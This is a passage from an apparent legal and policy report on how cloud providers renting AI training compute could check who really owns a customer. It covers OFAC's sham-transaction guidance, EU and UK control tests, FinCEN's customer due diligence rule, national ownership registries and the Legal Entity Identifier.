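On March 31, 2026, OFAC drew these cases together in its guidance on sham transactions, its term for transfers and arrangements that conceal a blocked person's continuing interest in property instead of ending it. In one example, a blocked oligarch moved his jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. In another, Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his minor children. OFAC decided that he still had an interest in the foundations, and stopped the foundations' money from moving through US banks even before it listed them.

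The guidance does not itself have the force of law. It lists seven warning signs, and OFAC says that none of them is decisive, alone or in combination. OFAC recommends the review when a firm finds information that a blocked person used to have an interest in the property. A sale between unrelated parties at market value in a competitive market is evidence that the transfer was genuine.

Law firms have read this as a change of emphasis. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) says OFAC has told companies "more than ever before" to look beyond shareholdings. Jenner & Block calls the 50 Percent Rule "a floor, not a ceiling" for a company's research.

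### D's sale of one percent of H

Suppose D sold 1 percent of H to a relative of founder F shortly before OFAC listed D. D now holds 49 percent of H, so neither H nor X meets the 50 percent ownership threshold. The table applies OFAC's seven signs to this sale.

| Warning sign | D's sale to F's relative |
|---|---|
| Commercially unreasonable terms | Unknown until the provider sees the price and proof of payment |
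| Transfer to a family member or close associate | Present in substance, since the buyer is a relative of D's majority owner |
| Unclear purpose | Probably present: the stake gives the buyer little say, and its main effect is to take D below 50 percent |
| Needlessly complex structure in higher-risk jurisdictions | Weak, with one holding company between D and X, but it depends on where H is registered |
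| Continued involvement of the blocked person | Present in H generally; for the sold shares, it depends on who votes them |
| Transfer near the time of listing | Present |
| Evasive responses | Depends on how H and X answer |

This justifies questions but probably not a conclusion. The provider should ask for the sale agreement, the bank record of the payment and an explanation of how the parties set the price. It should also ask whether D can buy the shares back, because such an option would be a contingent interest.

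If the sale was a sham, D still has its interest in the 1 percent, which brings its stake in H to 50 percent and means that both H and X are blocked. The case is harder if the relative is holding the shares for F. F is not on any list, so if D has given up the shares, blocked ownership of H stays at 49 percent. But F owns 60 percent of D and may well direct it, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the relative was following F's wishes or D's.

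The date of the sale also matters if a US person, such as a custodian bank, holds the H shares. Under the Russia-related regulations, a transfer before the listing gives the buyer no rights in blocked property unless the holder of the property had written notice of the transfer, or had recognised it in writing, before the listing. A sale agreement dated before the listing but produced only afterwards would not be enough. If D's listing came under a program with the same provision, the custodian would have to keep treating the 1 percent as D's.

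Even a genuine sale would settle only X's status. If D paid for the computing, or if X had promised D the weights, D could have an interest in the money or the model regardless of its stake in H.

### Control in EU and UK sanctions law

The European Union and the United Kingdom test for control as well as ownership. A company that a listed person controls can fall under an asset freeze even if that person owns none of it.

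| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 50 percent or more | 50 percent or more | More than 50 percent |
| Stakes of several listed persons | Added together | Added together | Generally added only if the holders act jointly or one controls another's rights |
| Control without that much ownership | Does not by itself block the company | Brings the company within the freeze, subject to rebuttal | Has the same effect as ownership |

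The Council of the EU changed the ownership threshold in its best-practice guidelines from "more than 50 percent" to "50 percent or more" in July 2024. The guidelines also list criteria for control, including the power to appoint or remove most of the board, control of a majority of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders, the right to use the company's assets, and the power to exercise a dominant influence without any formal right to it. Supplying funds or economic resources to a controlled company counts in principle as supplying them to the listed person. A firm can rebut this by showing, on the facts of the case, that the listed person will not use or benefit from them.

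Regulation 7 of the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 sets out the UK test for Russia-related sanctions. A listed person owns or controls a company if they hold more than half of its shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board. Without any of these, the person still meets the test if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, get the company's affairs conducted as they wish "in most cases or in significant respects", by any direct or indirect means.

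English judges have disagreed about how broadly to read those words. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, members of the Mints family, who were being sued by a Russian bank, argued that the case had to stop because two listed officials controlled the bank: President Vladimir Putin and Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the central bank that owned it. In January 2023 the High Court rejected the argument, holding that the test did not cover control through political office. The Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2023. It let the lawsuit continue on other grounds, but said that Nabiullina did control the bank, since the regulation covered control by whatever means. It recognised that on this reading Putin might control every company in Russia, and left it to the government to amend the wording if that was not the intention.

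The Court of Appeal had not needed to decide the point, so its remarks did not bind other judges. A month later the High Court took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*. Litasco, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, was claiming payment from a buyer who said that Putin controlled Litasco. The judge accepted that Putin could arguably take control of the company if he decided to, but held that the regulation concerned influence that already exists. In *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), a case about Russian banks in liquidation, the High Court distinguished legal from factual control and present from potential control, and again declined to infer control from Putin's general power. The UK government had issued guidance in November 2023 that it does not presume that a public official controls a private company just because the company is based in the official's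 country.

D's position in H is more ordinary than those of the heads of state and central bankers in these disputes. Suppose that the EU and the UK had also listed D. Before the sale, D's 50 percent of H would have met the EU ownership threshold but not the British one. At 49 percent it meets neither, so the question is whether D controls H. The other 51 percent is split into small stakes, so D wins any simple majority vote in which holders of more than 2 percent of the shares do not vote, even if all the other voters oppose it. That looks like existing influence "in most cases", even on the narrower reading in *Litasco*. H has half the votes in X and prevails there whenever a single small investor does not vote. A British provider would therefore have good reason to treat X as under D's control, and D would have gained very little by selling one percentage point of H.

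### Predictability against evasion

Firms have objected to this kind of uncertainty since the current 50 Percent Rule took effect. Subject to Inquiry's *Unpacking OFAC's Revised Guidance Regarding Its 50 Percent Rule* (2014) noted that OFAC had given little guidance on how much control or influence would matter. Davis Polk now argues that the 2026 guidance erodes the certainty the rule provided.

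The objection has some force, because under strict liability a firm that misjudged D's sale could be penalized even after careful checks. British firms face a similar problem. Since June 2022, the UK Treasury has been able to impose civil penalties without showing that a firm knew or suspected it was breaching sanctions. EU law, by contrast, protects a firm that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was in breach.

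But a pure ownership test would have missed Heritage Trust. Kerimov's formal share of every company in the chain was zero, and anyone with a relative they trust can arrange the same thing with a few documents. The test would mostly catch owners who hadn't tried to avoid it. Looking at control seems even more justified for orders as large and rare as X's.

OFAC's approach is also less open-ended than the British test. Its guidance starts with cases where a blocked person is known to have held an interest earlier, and in all three penalty cases someone had dealt personally with the oligarch or his representative. The cases don't show how OFAC would treat a provider that had no such contact, asked sensible questions and was deceived. The provider would be liable, but the penalty would probably be much smaller.

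A provider may have had such contact without its compliance staff knowing. At IPI, the senior member who had been to Nice had information the lawyers needed. Suppose that D had asked the cloud provider's sales team for 32,000 chips before D was listed, and that X then ordered the same number for the same dates. X's share register would not reveal the connection, so whoever reviews X's ownership should also ask the sales team who else has asked for those chips.

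## What the FinCEN rule makes banks ask their customers

A cloud provider that wants to know who owns Company X could borrow the questions that US banks have had to ask companies since May 2018. They come from the 2016 customer due diligence rule (CDD Rule) issued by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes anti-money-laundering rules. Before banks had to comply, they could open an account for a company without knowing who owned or controlled it. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) lists helping to prevent sanctions evasion among the rule's aims, but the rule counts ownership differently from OFAC. If X opened an account at a US bank, it would have to name only its own manager.

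### Institutions, customers and accounts

According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the rule covers federally regulated banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and firms that take or pass on orders for futures contracts. These institutions must identify the owners of corporations, limited liability companies, general partnerships and similar bodies formed abroad. The requirement doesn't apply to sole traders, whose businesses are not legally separate from them, or to most trusts that open an account themselves.

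The rule excludes many companies because a regulator or the public already has similar information about them. These include regulated banks and insurers, companies listed on the main US stock exchanges, and US companies that are at least 51 percent owned by a listed company. Companies listed only on a foreign exchange still have to name their owners. State-owned airlines and sovereign wealth funds must too, although a government usually holds the shares and there may be no individual owner to name.

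A developer that buys its chips on credit may not have to name its owners for that loan. The rule exempts accounts that only finance the purchase or lease of equipment, as long as the bank pays the seller or lessor directly and the customer cannot use the account to pay third parties or get a cash refund. FinCEN includes computers in this exemption and doesn't limit it to small businesses. It reasons that such accounts carry little risk of money laundering, which seems right, since the customer never handles the cash. But a government trying to control AI training is worried about the chips, which a customer can finance under the exemption without disclosing its owners. The bank must still watch for suspicious activity.

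### The equity prong and the control prong

The rule defines a beneficial owner in two ways, and most companies have to name people under both. Under the equity prong, the company names each individual who owns 25 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, which can be anywhere from zero to four people. Under the control prong, it names one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as the chief executive or the treasurer. The same person can be named under both prongs.

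The control prong requires much less than the British and European control tests, which also cover informal influence. FinCEN expects the customer to name only one senior official responsible for running the company. A hired chief executive who takes every important instruction from a hidden owner would qualify.

Some large owners never appear under the equity prong. If a trust holds 25 percent or more of a company, the regulation treats the trustee as the beneficial owner. A company owned by Heritage Trust would have named the trustee, even though OFAC found that Suleiman Kerimov still had an interest in the trust. If the trustee is a law firm, there may be no individual to name under this prong. Banks generally don't have to identify an investment fund's investors, and a nonprofit company has to name only a manager.

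### Checking that a person exists and checking that the person is the owner

The regulation itself, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, divides the work between the customer and the bank. In outline:

1. The person opening the account gives the name, date of birth, address and identification number of each beneficial owner. This person need not be an owner.
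2. The same person certifies that the information is accurate "to the best of the individual's knowledge".
3. The bank verifies the identity of each individual named, for example from a copy of a passport. It can do this within a reasonable time after the account opens, as NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, a guide from the US regulator of credit unions, explains.
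4. The bank keeps the identifying information until five years after the account closes. It doesn't file the form with FinCEN.

In the third step, the bank verifies that the person named exists and that the details match, but not that this person owns the company. The bank may rely on what the customer tells it about ownership, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. FinCEN says a bank need not independently investigate a customer's ownership structure.

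A bank can do what the rule requires and still identify the wrong person as the owner. For example, Ms Lim holds the shares of a printing company for her brother. She tells the bank that she owns 100 percent and hands over a copy of her passport. The passport is genuine and the share register matches what she said, so the bank has met the rule's requirements.

Ms Lim's answer is wrong under the rule, which covers ownership through any "contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise". FinCEN also says a company may not name a nominee. But FinCEN makes the customer responsible for naming the real owner, so the bank isn't at fault unless it had reason to doubt her. The bank would have had reason to doubt her if the brother had come to the meeting and answered all the questions about the business.

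The form still has some value when the answer is false, because it ties the account to a real person whom investigators can find and question, and it records what the company told the bank. This helps after a crime, but a cloud provider deciding whether to start a training run needs to know the owner beforehand, because the developer can copy the weights elsewhere long before an investigation ends.

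### The relief of February 2026 and the proposed revision

The original rule made banks identify and verify the owners each time a company opened a new account, even if it already had several. On February 13, 2026, FinCEN lifted this requirement in an order numbered FIN-2026-R001. Banks had wanted the change since 2016, according to Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary. A bank that uses the relief now has to identify and verify a company's owners only:

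- when the company first opens an account with it;
- when the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures for monitoring customers require it.

Suppose a founder owned all of X when it opened its first account at a US bank in 2024, and sold the company to H and the small investors a year later. X now opens a second account to pay for computing. Under the original rule, X would have had to file a new form or confirm that the old one was still accurate. Under the relief, the bank can leave the 2024 form in place, which still names the founder as owner, until it learns of the sale or its own procedures prompt it to ask. A routine periodic review doesn't by itself require the bank to ask.

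The relief probably makes little difference with a customer determined to lie, who could have falsely confirmed the old form. It matters more for a company that would have answered truthfully if asked. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office for small businesses, FinCEN judged that the relief was unlikely to undermine the risk-based system.

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed revising the rule, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes. The revision would write the February relief into the regulation. It would confirm that banks may ask for more information about beneficial owners, including their immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification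 number in place of a Social Security number. The last two changes carry out an executive order that is partly about unlawful immigration. None of the changes alters the 25 percent threshold or makes banks check who really owns a company.

### How the 25 percent and 50 percent thresholds differ

A bank's form can omit owners who matter under OFAC's rule, even though its 25 percent threshold is lower than OFAC's 50 percent. If five blocked persons each own 10 percent of a company, OFAC adds their stakes together and the company is blocked. The equity prong considers each individual separately, and none of the five reaches 25 percent, so the company could complete the form truthfully without naming any of them. A bank can choose a lower threshold, but blocked persons could stay below any threshold above zero by dividing their combined 50 percent into smaller stakes.

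The two rules also treat indirect stakes differently. OFAC passes blocked status down from company to company. FinCEN multiplies, as an example in its FAQs shows. Company A and Company B each own half of a bank's customer. Allan owns 60 percent of A, and Betty owns the other 40 percent. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B. Betty's share of the customer is

(0.40 × 0.50) + (⅓ × 0.50) = 20 percent + 16⅔ percent = 36⅔ percent.

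The customer must name Allan, who has 30 percent, and Betty, but not Carl and Diane, who have 16⅔ percent each. The table extends FinCEN's example to show what would happen under OFAC's rule if only some of these people were blocked.

| Who is blocked | Share of the customer by FinCEN's method | Named under the equity prong | Customer blocked under OFAC's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 30% | Yes | Yes, through A |
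| Betty | 36⅔% | Yes | No |
| Carl | 16⅔% | No | No |
| Carl and Diane | 16⅔% each | No | Yes, through B |

Betty has the largest share of anyone, but she owns less than half of A and less than half of B, so blocking her would not block the customer. Carl and Diane together own two-thirds of B. If both were blocked, B would be blocked too, and so would the customer, because B owns half of it. A bank that searched OFAC's list only for the names on the form would still clear the customer, because Carl and Diane are not on the form.

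Five sanctioned people with equal stakes in one company must be fairly unusual. The two rules probably give different results more often when there is a chain of holding companies. If a blocked individual owns half of the first company and each company owns half of the next, the individual indirectly owns 25 percent of the second company, just enough to be listed as an owner on its form, and 12.5 percent of the third, which is too little. OFAC's rule still blocks all three companies.

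### Company X's form

For founder F, FinCEN's method gives

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 15 percent of X.

F is therefore not a beneficial owner of X under the equity prong. The small investors in X each hold less than 10 percent, and those further up the chain have even smaller shares of X. No individual reaches 25 percent, so X names only the manager who satisfies the control prong. The form is complete and truthful, and the bank can easily verify the manager's passport.

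Developer D's multiplied share of X is exactly 25 percent, but D is a company and the rule asks for individuals, so neither D nor H has to appear on the form. Naming F wouldn't help much either. If F owned all of D, F's share of X would rise to 25 percent and F would appear on the form. The bank would then search OFAC's list for F and find nothing, because only D is on it. To discover the problem, the bank would have to ask which companies connect F to X.

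D's sale of one percentage point of H can take X out of the 50 Percent Rule, but it doesn't change the form either. F's share of X falls from 15 percent to 14.7 percent, and X still names only its manager.

A US bank could therefore comply with FinCEN's rule and still be liable to OFAC for letting X use its account. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the examiners' manual of the FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors, notes that information about beneficial owners may help to identify sanctioned parties, and leaves each bank to set out how it will use the information. Since sanctions liability is strict, a careful bank would also ask X to name the companies in the chain, which FinCEN allows but doesn't require.

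### What a bank account tells a compute operator

FinCEN's CDD Rule doesn't cover cloud providers or data-center companies, so it doesn't require them to ask X anything. The Commerce Department has proposed a separate identity rule for cloud providers. In the meantime, a provider might be somewhat reassured that X pays from an account at a US bank.

If the bank opened X's account after the rule began to apply, and no exclusion or exemption covered it, then someone acting for X named at least one individual and the bank checked that this individual exists. The bank also has to understand what X wants the account for and watch for suspicious transactions. These steps make it less likely that X is just a name someone recently made up and backed with forged papers.

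The provider can't assume even this much about every account. Banks did not have to collect owners' names for accounts that companies opened before May 11, 2018, so if someone buys an old company with an old account, the bank may never have asked them who owns it. X is also a Singapore company and may well use a bank there, which would follow Singapore's rules.

The provider has no right to see the form. One covered institution can rely on another's checks if the other is federally regulated and certifies each year, under a contract, that it has carried them out. The regulation doesn't extend this arrangement to cloud providers. A bank that reports X's transactions to FinCEN as suspicious must keep the report confidential, so the provider can't infer anything from the bank's silence.

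X could give the provider a copy of the form, and the provider could require this in the contract. The copy would be useful if X had told the bank something different from what it told the provider. But it would still be X's own account of its ownership, and in this case an honest copy would show the manager's name and nothing about H, D or F.

The payments into X's account would probably be more revealing. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 32,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $138 million. If D sent X that sum a week before X paid the provider, the bank would see both transfers, but the provider would see only the second. Before reserving the chips, the provider could ask X to show where the money came from.

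## Beneficial ownership registries and how their entries are checked

The form that Company X completes for its bank stays in the bank's files. Many countries also require companies to report their beneficial owners to a central state registry. A registry entry is still the company's own statement, but the company made it under threat of a penalty and perhaps years before it wanted any chips.

### What a registry records and checks

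A company or its agent usually files a report when the company registers and a new one when its owners change. The report names each individual whose stake reaches a threshold, often 25 percent, and anyone who controls the company in another way.

A beneficial ownership registry is different from an ordinary company register, which lists directors and in many countries also shareholders. If Ms Lim holds a printing company's shares for her brother, the ordinary register should list her as the legal owner, while the beneficial ownership registry should name her brother. When nobody is hiding anything, the ordinary register can be more useful to a cloud provider, because it names the companies in an ownership chain as well as the people.

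Software can reject a future date of birth, and a passport check can show that the named person exists, but neither confirms that the person owns the company. That requires examining contracts, payments and family ties, which registrars with millions of companies rarely do. The United Kingdom and the EU also require banks to report discrepancies between the registry and what they know about a customer. This catches careless companies, but not those that tell their bank and the registrar the same lie.

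The international standard is FATF's Recommendation 24. Under the version revised in March 2022, countries should hold "adequate, accurate and up-to-date" information on beneficial owners in a registry or an equally efficient alternative. The ownership threshold may not exceed 25 percent, and FATF suggests a month as a reasonable time for recording changes. Countries don't have to make this information public.

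FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 52 percent of the 120 jurisdictions assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9 percent were effective at preventing the misuse of companies. A good rating can go out of date quickly. FATF raised the United States from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" on Recommendation 24 in March 2024, and a year later the US Treasury exempted almost all companies from reporting their beneficial owners.

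### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From January 2024, companies had to tell FinCEN about everyone who owned at least 25 percent of them or exercised substantial control over them. A bank's form, by contrast, requires the name of only one manager. A wilfully false report to FinCEN can bring a fine and up to two years in prison.

The Act exempted 23 kinds of company from the start, including any company with more than 20 full-time employees, an office in the United States and more than $5 million a year in receipts. An American AI developer that could afford 32,000 chips would often have met those conditions, so even the original registry would have missed some of the companies that matter most for large training runs. It would have been more useful for the small holding companies around them.

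FinCEN (2025) then published an interim rule on March 26, 2025, that exempted all companies formed in the United States. It announced a final rule on August 11, 2026, that made the exemption permanent. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they may leave out any owner who is a US person. If all their owners are US persons, they name no owners, according to *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm McDermott.

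The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on its owners' nationality. A foreigner can generally form a US company in the same way as a resident, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A foreign developer can therefore avoid reporting to FinCEN by forming its customer company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one there. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the exemption's risks, and the Treasury disagreed.

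Opponents of the Act had argued in court that Congress had no power to pass it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that district courts suspended the reporting duty in late 2024 and early 2025, and that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Act against a general constitutional challenge in December 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear two cases about the Act on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

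The remaining dispute is whether the Treasury may exempt nearly everyone the Act covers. On October 27, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn both the interim and the final rule. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that the exemptions stay in force during the lawsuit, but that domestic companies may have to report again if the states win.

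The states also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting what it has already collected. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), the database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, and foreign companies had filed only about 15,000 of them, or less than 0.1 percent. FinCEN plans to delete the records of domestic companies and of people it reasonably believes to be US persons, based on documents such as US passports and driver's licences. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* describes this as a one-time deletion that will exclude anything filed after February 10, 2027. Because the deletion covers domestic companies regardless of who owns them, it would presumably also remove what Delaware companies reported about foreign owners. Sidley says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

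Few agencies can search the database yet. GAO reports that six federal law enforcement agencies received access in a pilot program, but the Postal Inspection Service and IRS Criminal Investigation gave up their access in mid-2025, and the FBI's access expired in February 2026. That left the Secret Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and Homeland Security Investigations. The Treasury office that handles security risks from foreign investment signed an access agreement by the end of March 2026. Foreign investigators have to go through a US federal agency. The Act also lets banks search with the customer's consent, but FinCEN has postponed the later phases of the program, including the one for banks. Cloud providers are not permitted users.

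State records don't fill the gap. GAO found that Delaware doesn't collect the names of the members or managers of limited liability companies (LLCs), a common form for shell companies. The state does require the company's registered agent to keep a record of a contact person and take steps to verify the identity of the customer who forms the company. New York's LLC ownership law took effect in January 2026, but it uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so it applies only to LLCs formed abroad.

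### The United Kingdom

Companies House, the agency that keeps the British register, lets anyone in the world search it online for free. Since 2016, UK companies have had to name their people with significant control (PSCs). According to the agency's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these include people with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, people who can appoint or remove directors, and people who influence key decisions without formal ownership.

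For years Companies House had little power to question what companies filed. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for Companies House, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to show how easy this was. In 2018 he became the first person in Britain convicted of filing false company information, and he had to pay about £12,000 in fines and costs. Other errors came from the design of the early form for reporting people with significant control (PSCs), which had a free-text field for nationality. People entered "British" in hundreds of different ways.

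Since March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has allowed Companies House to query, reject and remove information. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking office, and existing directors and people with significant control have followed in stages. They can verify online with an identity document or through an authorised provider, such as an accountancy firm.

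By November 11, 2026, after a year of identity checks, 88.1 percent of companies had met the verification requirements linked to their confirmation statement, the yearly filing in which a company confirms its details. A further 11.4 percent were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. The title counts appointments rather than people, and one person can be a director of several companies. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90 percent of live companies have completed the process. The first prosecutions over identity verification came in September 2026, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

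Identity verification would have stopped Brewer, because Cable would have had to take part, but it wouldn't stop a nominee such as Ms Lim, who can verify her own identity in a few minutes. The agency's new powers to demand evidence could help more with nominees, but it can use them on only a small share of the companies on its register.

### The European Union

A 2018 EU directive required member states to let any member of the public see who owned a company, but the Court of Justice of the EU struck down public access on November 22, 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. A company called Sovim and a businessman identified only as WM had asked Luxembourg's registry to hide their information, and WM argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. The court held that public access interfered with private life and personal data more than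 was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and several other countries closed their registries to the public within days.

The court said that some people outside the authorities also had a legitimate interest in the information, including journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering, and people likely to enter into a transaction with the company. The EU codified this in Directive 2024/1640, part of its 2024 anti-money-laundering package. The directive lists who may have access, including anyone who is likely to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing. The registry normally has 12 working days to answer a request. Member states had to adopt these access rules by July 10, 2026.

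A cloud provider outside the EU could apply as a prospective supplier. It would probably have a good case if it suspected that its customer's payment came from crime. Its case would be weaker if it only wanted to know whether the customer was fronting for an unlicensed AI developer, because the directive doesn't mention export controls or the licensing of AI training.

Most of the package applies from July 10, 2027. Registries will then have the power to verify entries and, in some cases, to inspect a company's premises. Regulation 2024/1624 changes the ownership threshold from more than 25 percent to 25 percent or more, and lets the European Commission lower it to 15 percent for higher-risk kinds of company.

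### Singapore, Malaysia and the British Virgin Islands

Company X is registered in Singapore, and much of the rented computing in the region runs in data centers there or across the border in Malaysia. Singapore companies have had to keep a register of their controllers since 2017 and file it with the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), which runs the company register, since 2020. The register of controllers covers anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, and anyone else with significant influence or control. Only ACRA and other public agencies may look at it.

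In June 2025 Singapore began requiring companies to tell ACRA whom their nominee directors and shareholders act for, and raised the maximum fine for breaking the register rules from S$5,000 to S$25,000. The public can see that a director is a nominee but not whom the director acts for. A provider can use this information to ask X why its only local director is a nominee and who gives that director instructions. The fine is tiny compared with a chip rental of roughly $138 million, but knowingly lying to ACRA is also a crime.

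However, anyone can buy a company's business profile from ACRA for a few dollars. The profile lists the directors and, for a private company like X, the shareholders and their holdings.

Malaysia added beneficial ownership reporting to its company law in April 2024. The threshold is lower, at 20 percent, and companies file with the Companies Commission of Malaysia. As in Singapore, the general public can buy basic company and shareholder details but cannot see the ownership reports. A false statement to the commission can bring up to ten years in prison.

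Ownership is harder for an outsider to check in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), where one of the companies between Heritage Trust and its Luminar shares had its seat. The public cannot look up a BVI company's shareholders, which has long attracted owners who value privacy. Since January 2025, companies have had to file their shareholders and their beneficial owners with the registrar, with a threshold of 10 percent. Older companies had a year to do so. The government has planned to give people with a legitimate interest access to information about owners, but only those with 25 percent or more. FATF put the territory on its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring in June 2025.

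The BVI's 10 percent threshold makes its rule formally stricter than the British one, but the British register is far more useful to a cloud provider because the provider can read it.

### How accurate the entries are

In the best-known test of a registry, *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK ran automated checks on Britain's entire PSC register, which then covered about four million companies. They found about 4,000 beneficial owners recorded as under two years old. More than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their owner, which the rules mostly don't allow. If each error concerned a different company, the two problems affected about 0.1 percent and 0.25 percent of companies on the register.

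Those rates are low, but the method catches only entries that are impossible or visibly break a rule. It wouldn't catch Ms Lim, whose age and address are plausible. The true error rate must be higher, and software can't determine it from the register alone.

Since 2022, foreign companies that own land in the UK have had to name their beneficial owners in a separate Register of Overseas Entities. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) matched that register against the government's list of about 152,000 properties in England and Wales held by overseas companies. For about 109,000 of them, or 71 percent, essential information about the owners was missing or not public.

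The 71 percent figure measures missing information, not false entries. Many of the companies had complied with the law. They were often held through trusts, for example, and the government collected details about trusts that it did not publish. The study is therefore better evidence that owners can easily and lawfully stay out of public view than that they lie. Both results predate the British identity checks, which should reduce entries naming invented people but won't affect trusts.

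Neither study compared entries with proof of who controlled each company. That would take something like investigators who could demand contracts and bank records from a random sample of companies. Without that comparison, a provider can treat a suspicious registry entry as a reason to ask questions, but it has no measurement of how often a normal-looking entry is right.

The American database has a different gap, because about half of the companies expected to report, and perhaps more, never did. FinCEN had expected reports from about 32.5 million companies and held 16.4 million reports in March 2026. GAO's text puts the number of companies still covered at about 124,000, but a footnote gives FinCEN's estimate that about 20,000 would comply in the first year. The 15,000 foreign reports could therefore cover most of the companies still required to file, or only about an eighth of them.

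### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other legal entity. The LEI database is free to search and covers companies from almost every country. Regulators created the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had struggled to work out how much the many companies in the Lehman Brothers group owed them. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation runs the system, and accredited issuers check each applicant's name, address and registration number, usually against the local company register.

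In sanctions screening, an LEI helps a provider identify the right company when two companies have nearly the same name or when one company's name has several spellings in Latin script. Holders must renew their LEI records every year, but many let them lapse, so a lapsed record may list an outdated address or parent company.

Each company also reports its direct and ultimate parents, but only if they include the company in their consolidated accounts. Someone who owns 30 percent usually doesn't appear, and neither does an individual. A company can also give a reason for naming no parent, such as that its owners are natural persons or that no parent consolidates it. The issuer can often do little to check that reason.

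Whether X reports a parent would depend on accounting. Under international accounting standards, H might have to consolidate X if its half of the shares lets it direct X's business in practice, but H's accountants could also conclude that it doesn't. X would then truthfully report no parent. The same question comes up between D and H. X may not have an LEI at all, because financial regulators require the code mainly for companies that trade securities or derivatives, and a company doesn't need one to rent chips.

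### Looking up Company X

The table shows what a cloud provider in another country could find if every filing is honest. The first row uses the original facts about X, and the other rows change where X or H is registered.

| Place of registration | What the records would contain | What a foreign provider could see |
|---|---|---|
| X in Singapore | H and the small investors as shareholders; H, and possibly people behind it, as controllers | The shareholders |
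| X and H in Singapore | The same, plus D as holder of half of H | The shareholders of both, including D |
| X in Singapore, H in the BVI | D as a shareholder of H; F as a beneficial owner of H with 30 percent | H's name, but probably not its owners |
| X in Delaware | No ownership report at FinCEN | No owners |
| X and H in the UK, D abroad | F as H's person with significant control; D as H's shareholder | Both |

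In the second row, the provider can find D by buying two cheap, ordinary shareholder records. X's business profile shows H, and H's profile shows D, whose name is on the government's list. Founder F's multiplied stake in X is only 15 percent, below the thresholds in Singapore, Malaysia and the EU, so a beneficial ownership report might not mention F unless F counted as controlling X in some other way.

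The British row shows why a provider should read both kinds of record. H would appear on the PSC register as X's owner, because a UK company that keeps its own PSC information can be listed in place of the individuals behind it. D, as a foreign company, normally can't, so the register would instead name F, who holds most of D's shares but is on no list. D would appear in the shareholder list that H files with Companies House, which the provider would have to open separately.

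If H were a foreign company too, X might name no one on the PSC register. UK law treats a person as holding shares through a company only if that person has a majority stake in the company or dominant influence over it, and D has exactly half of H. X would have to decide whether D has dominant influence over H, and if X wanted to avoid naming F, it could argue that D does not.

Because H is in the BVI, the provider would have to ask H for its records. BVI companies routinely get a certificate of incumbency, which can list the directors and shareholders, from their registered agent, and banks often ask for one. The provider could make a recent certificate a condition of the contract and have the agent send it directly, so that X can't alter it. The certificate would name D as a shareholder if D held the shares in its own name, but if D had put them in a nominee's name, it would name the nominee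 instead.

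## Ownership tests in export rules for chips and rented computing

A cloud provider that buys the right company records may be able to trace X to H and H to D. Until November 2026, US export law gave a provider in Singapore or Malaysia little reason to try. BIS now has two ownership tests. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended, counts shares much as OFAC does. The remote access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

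### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

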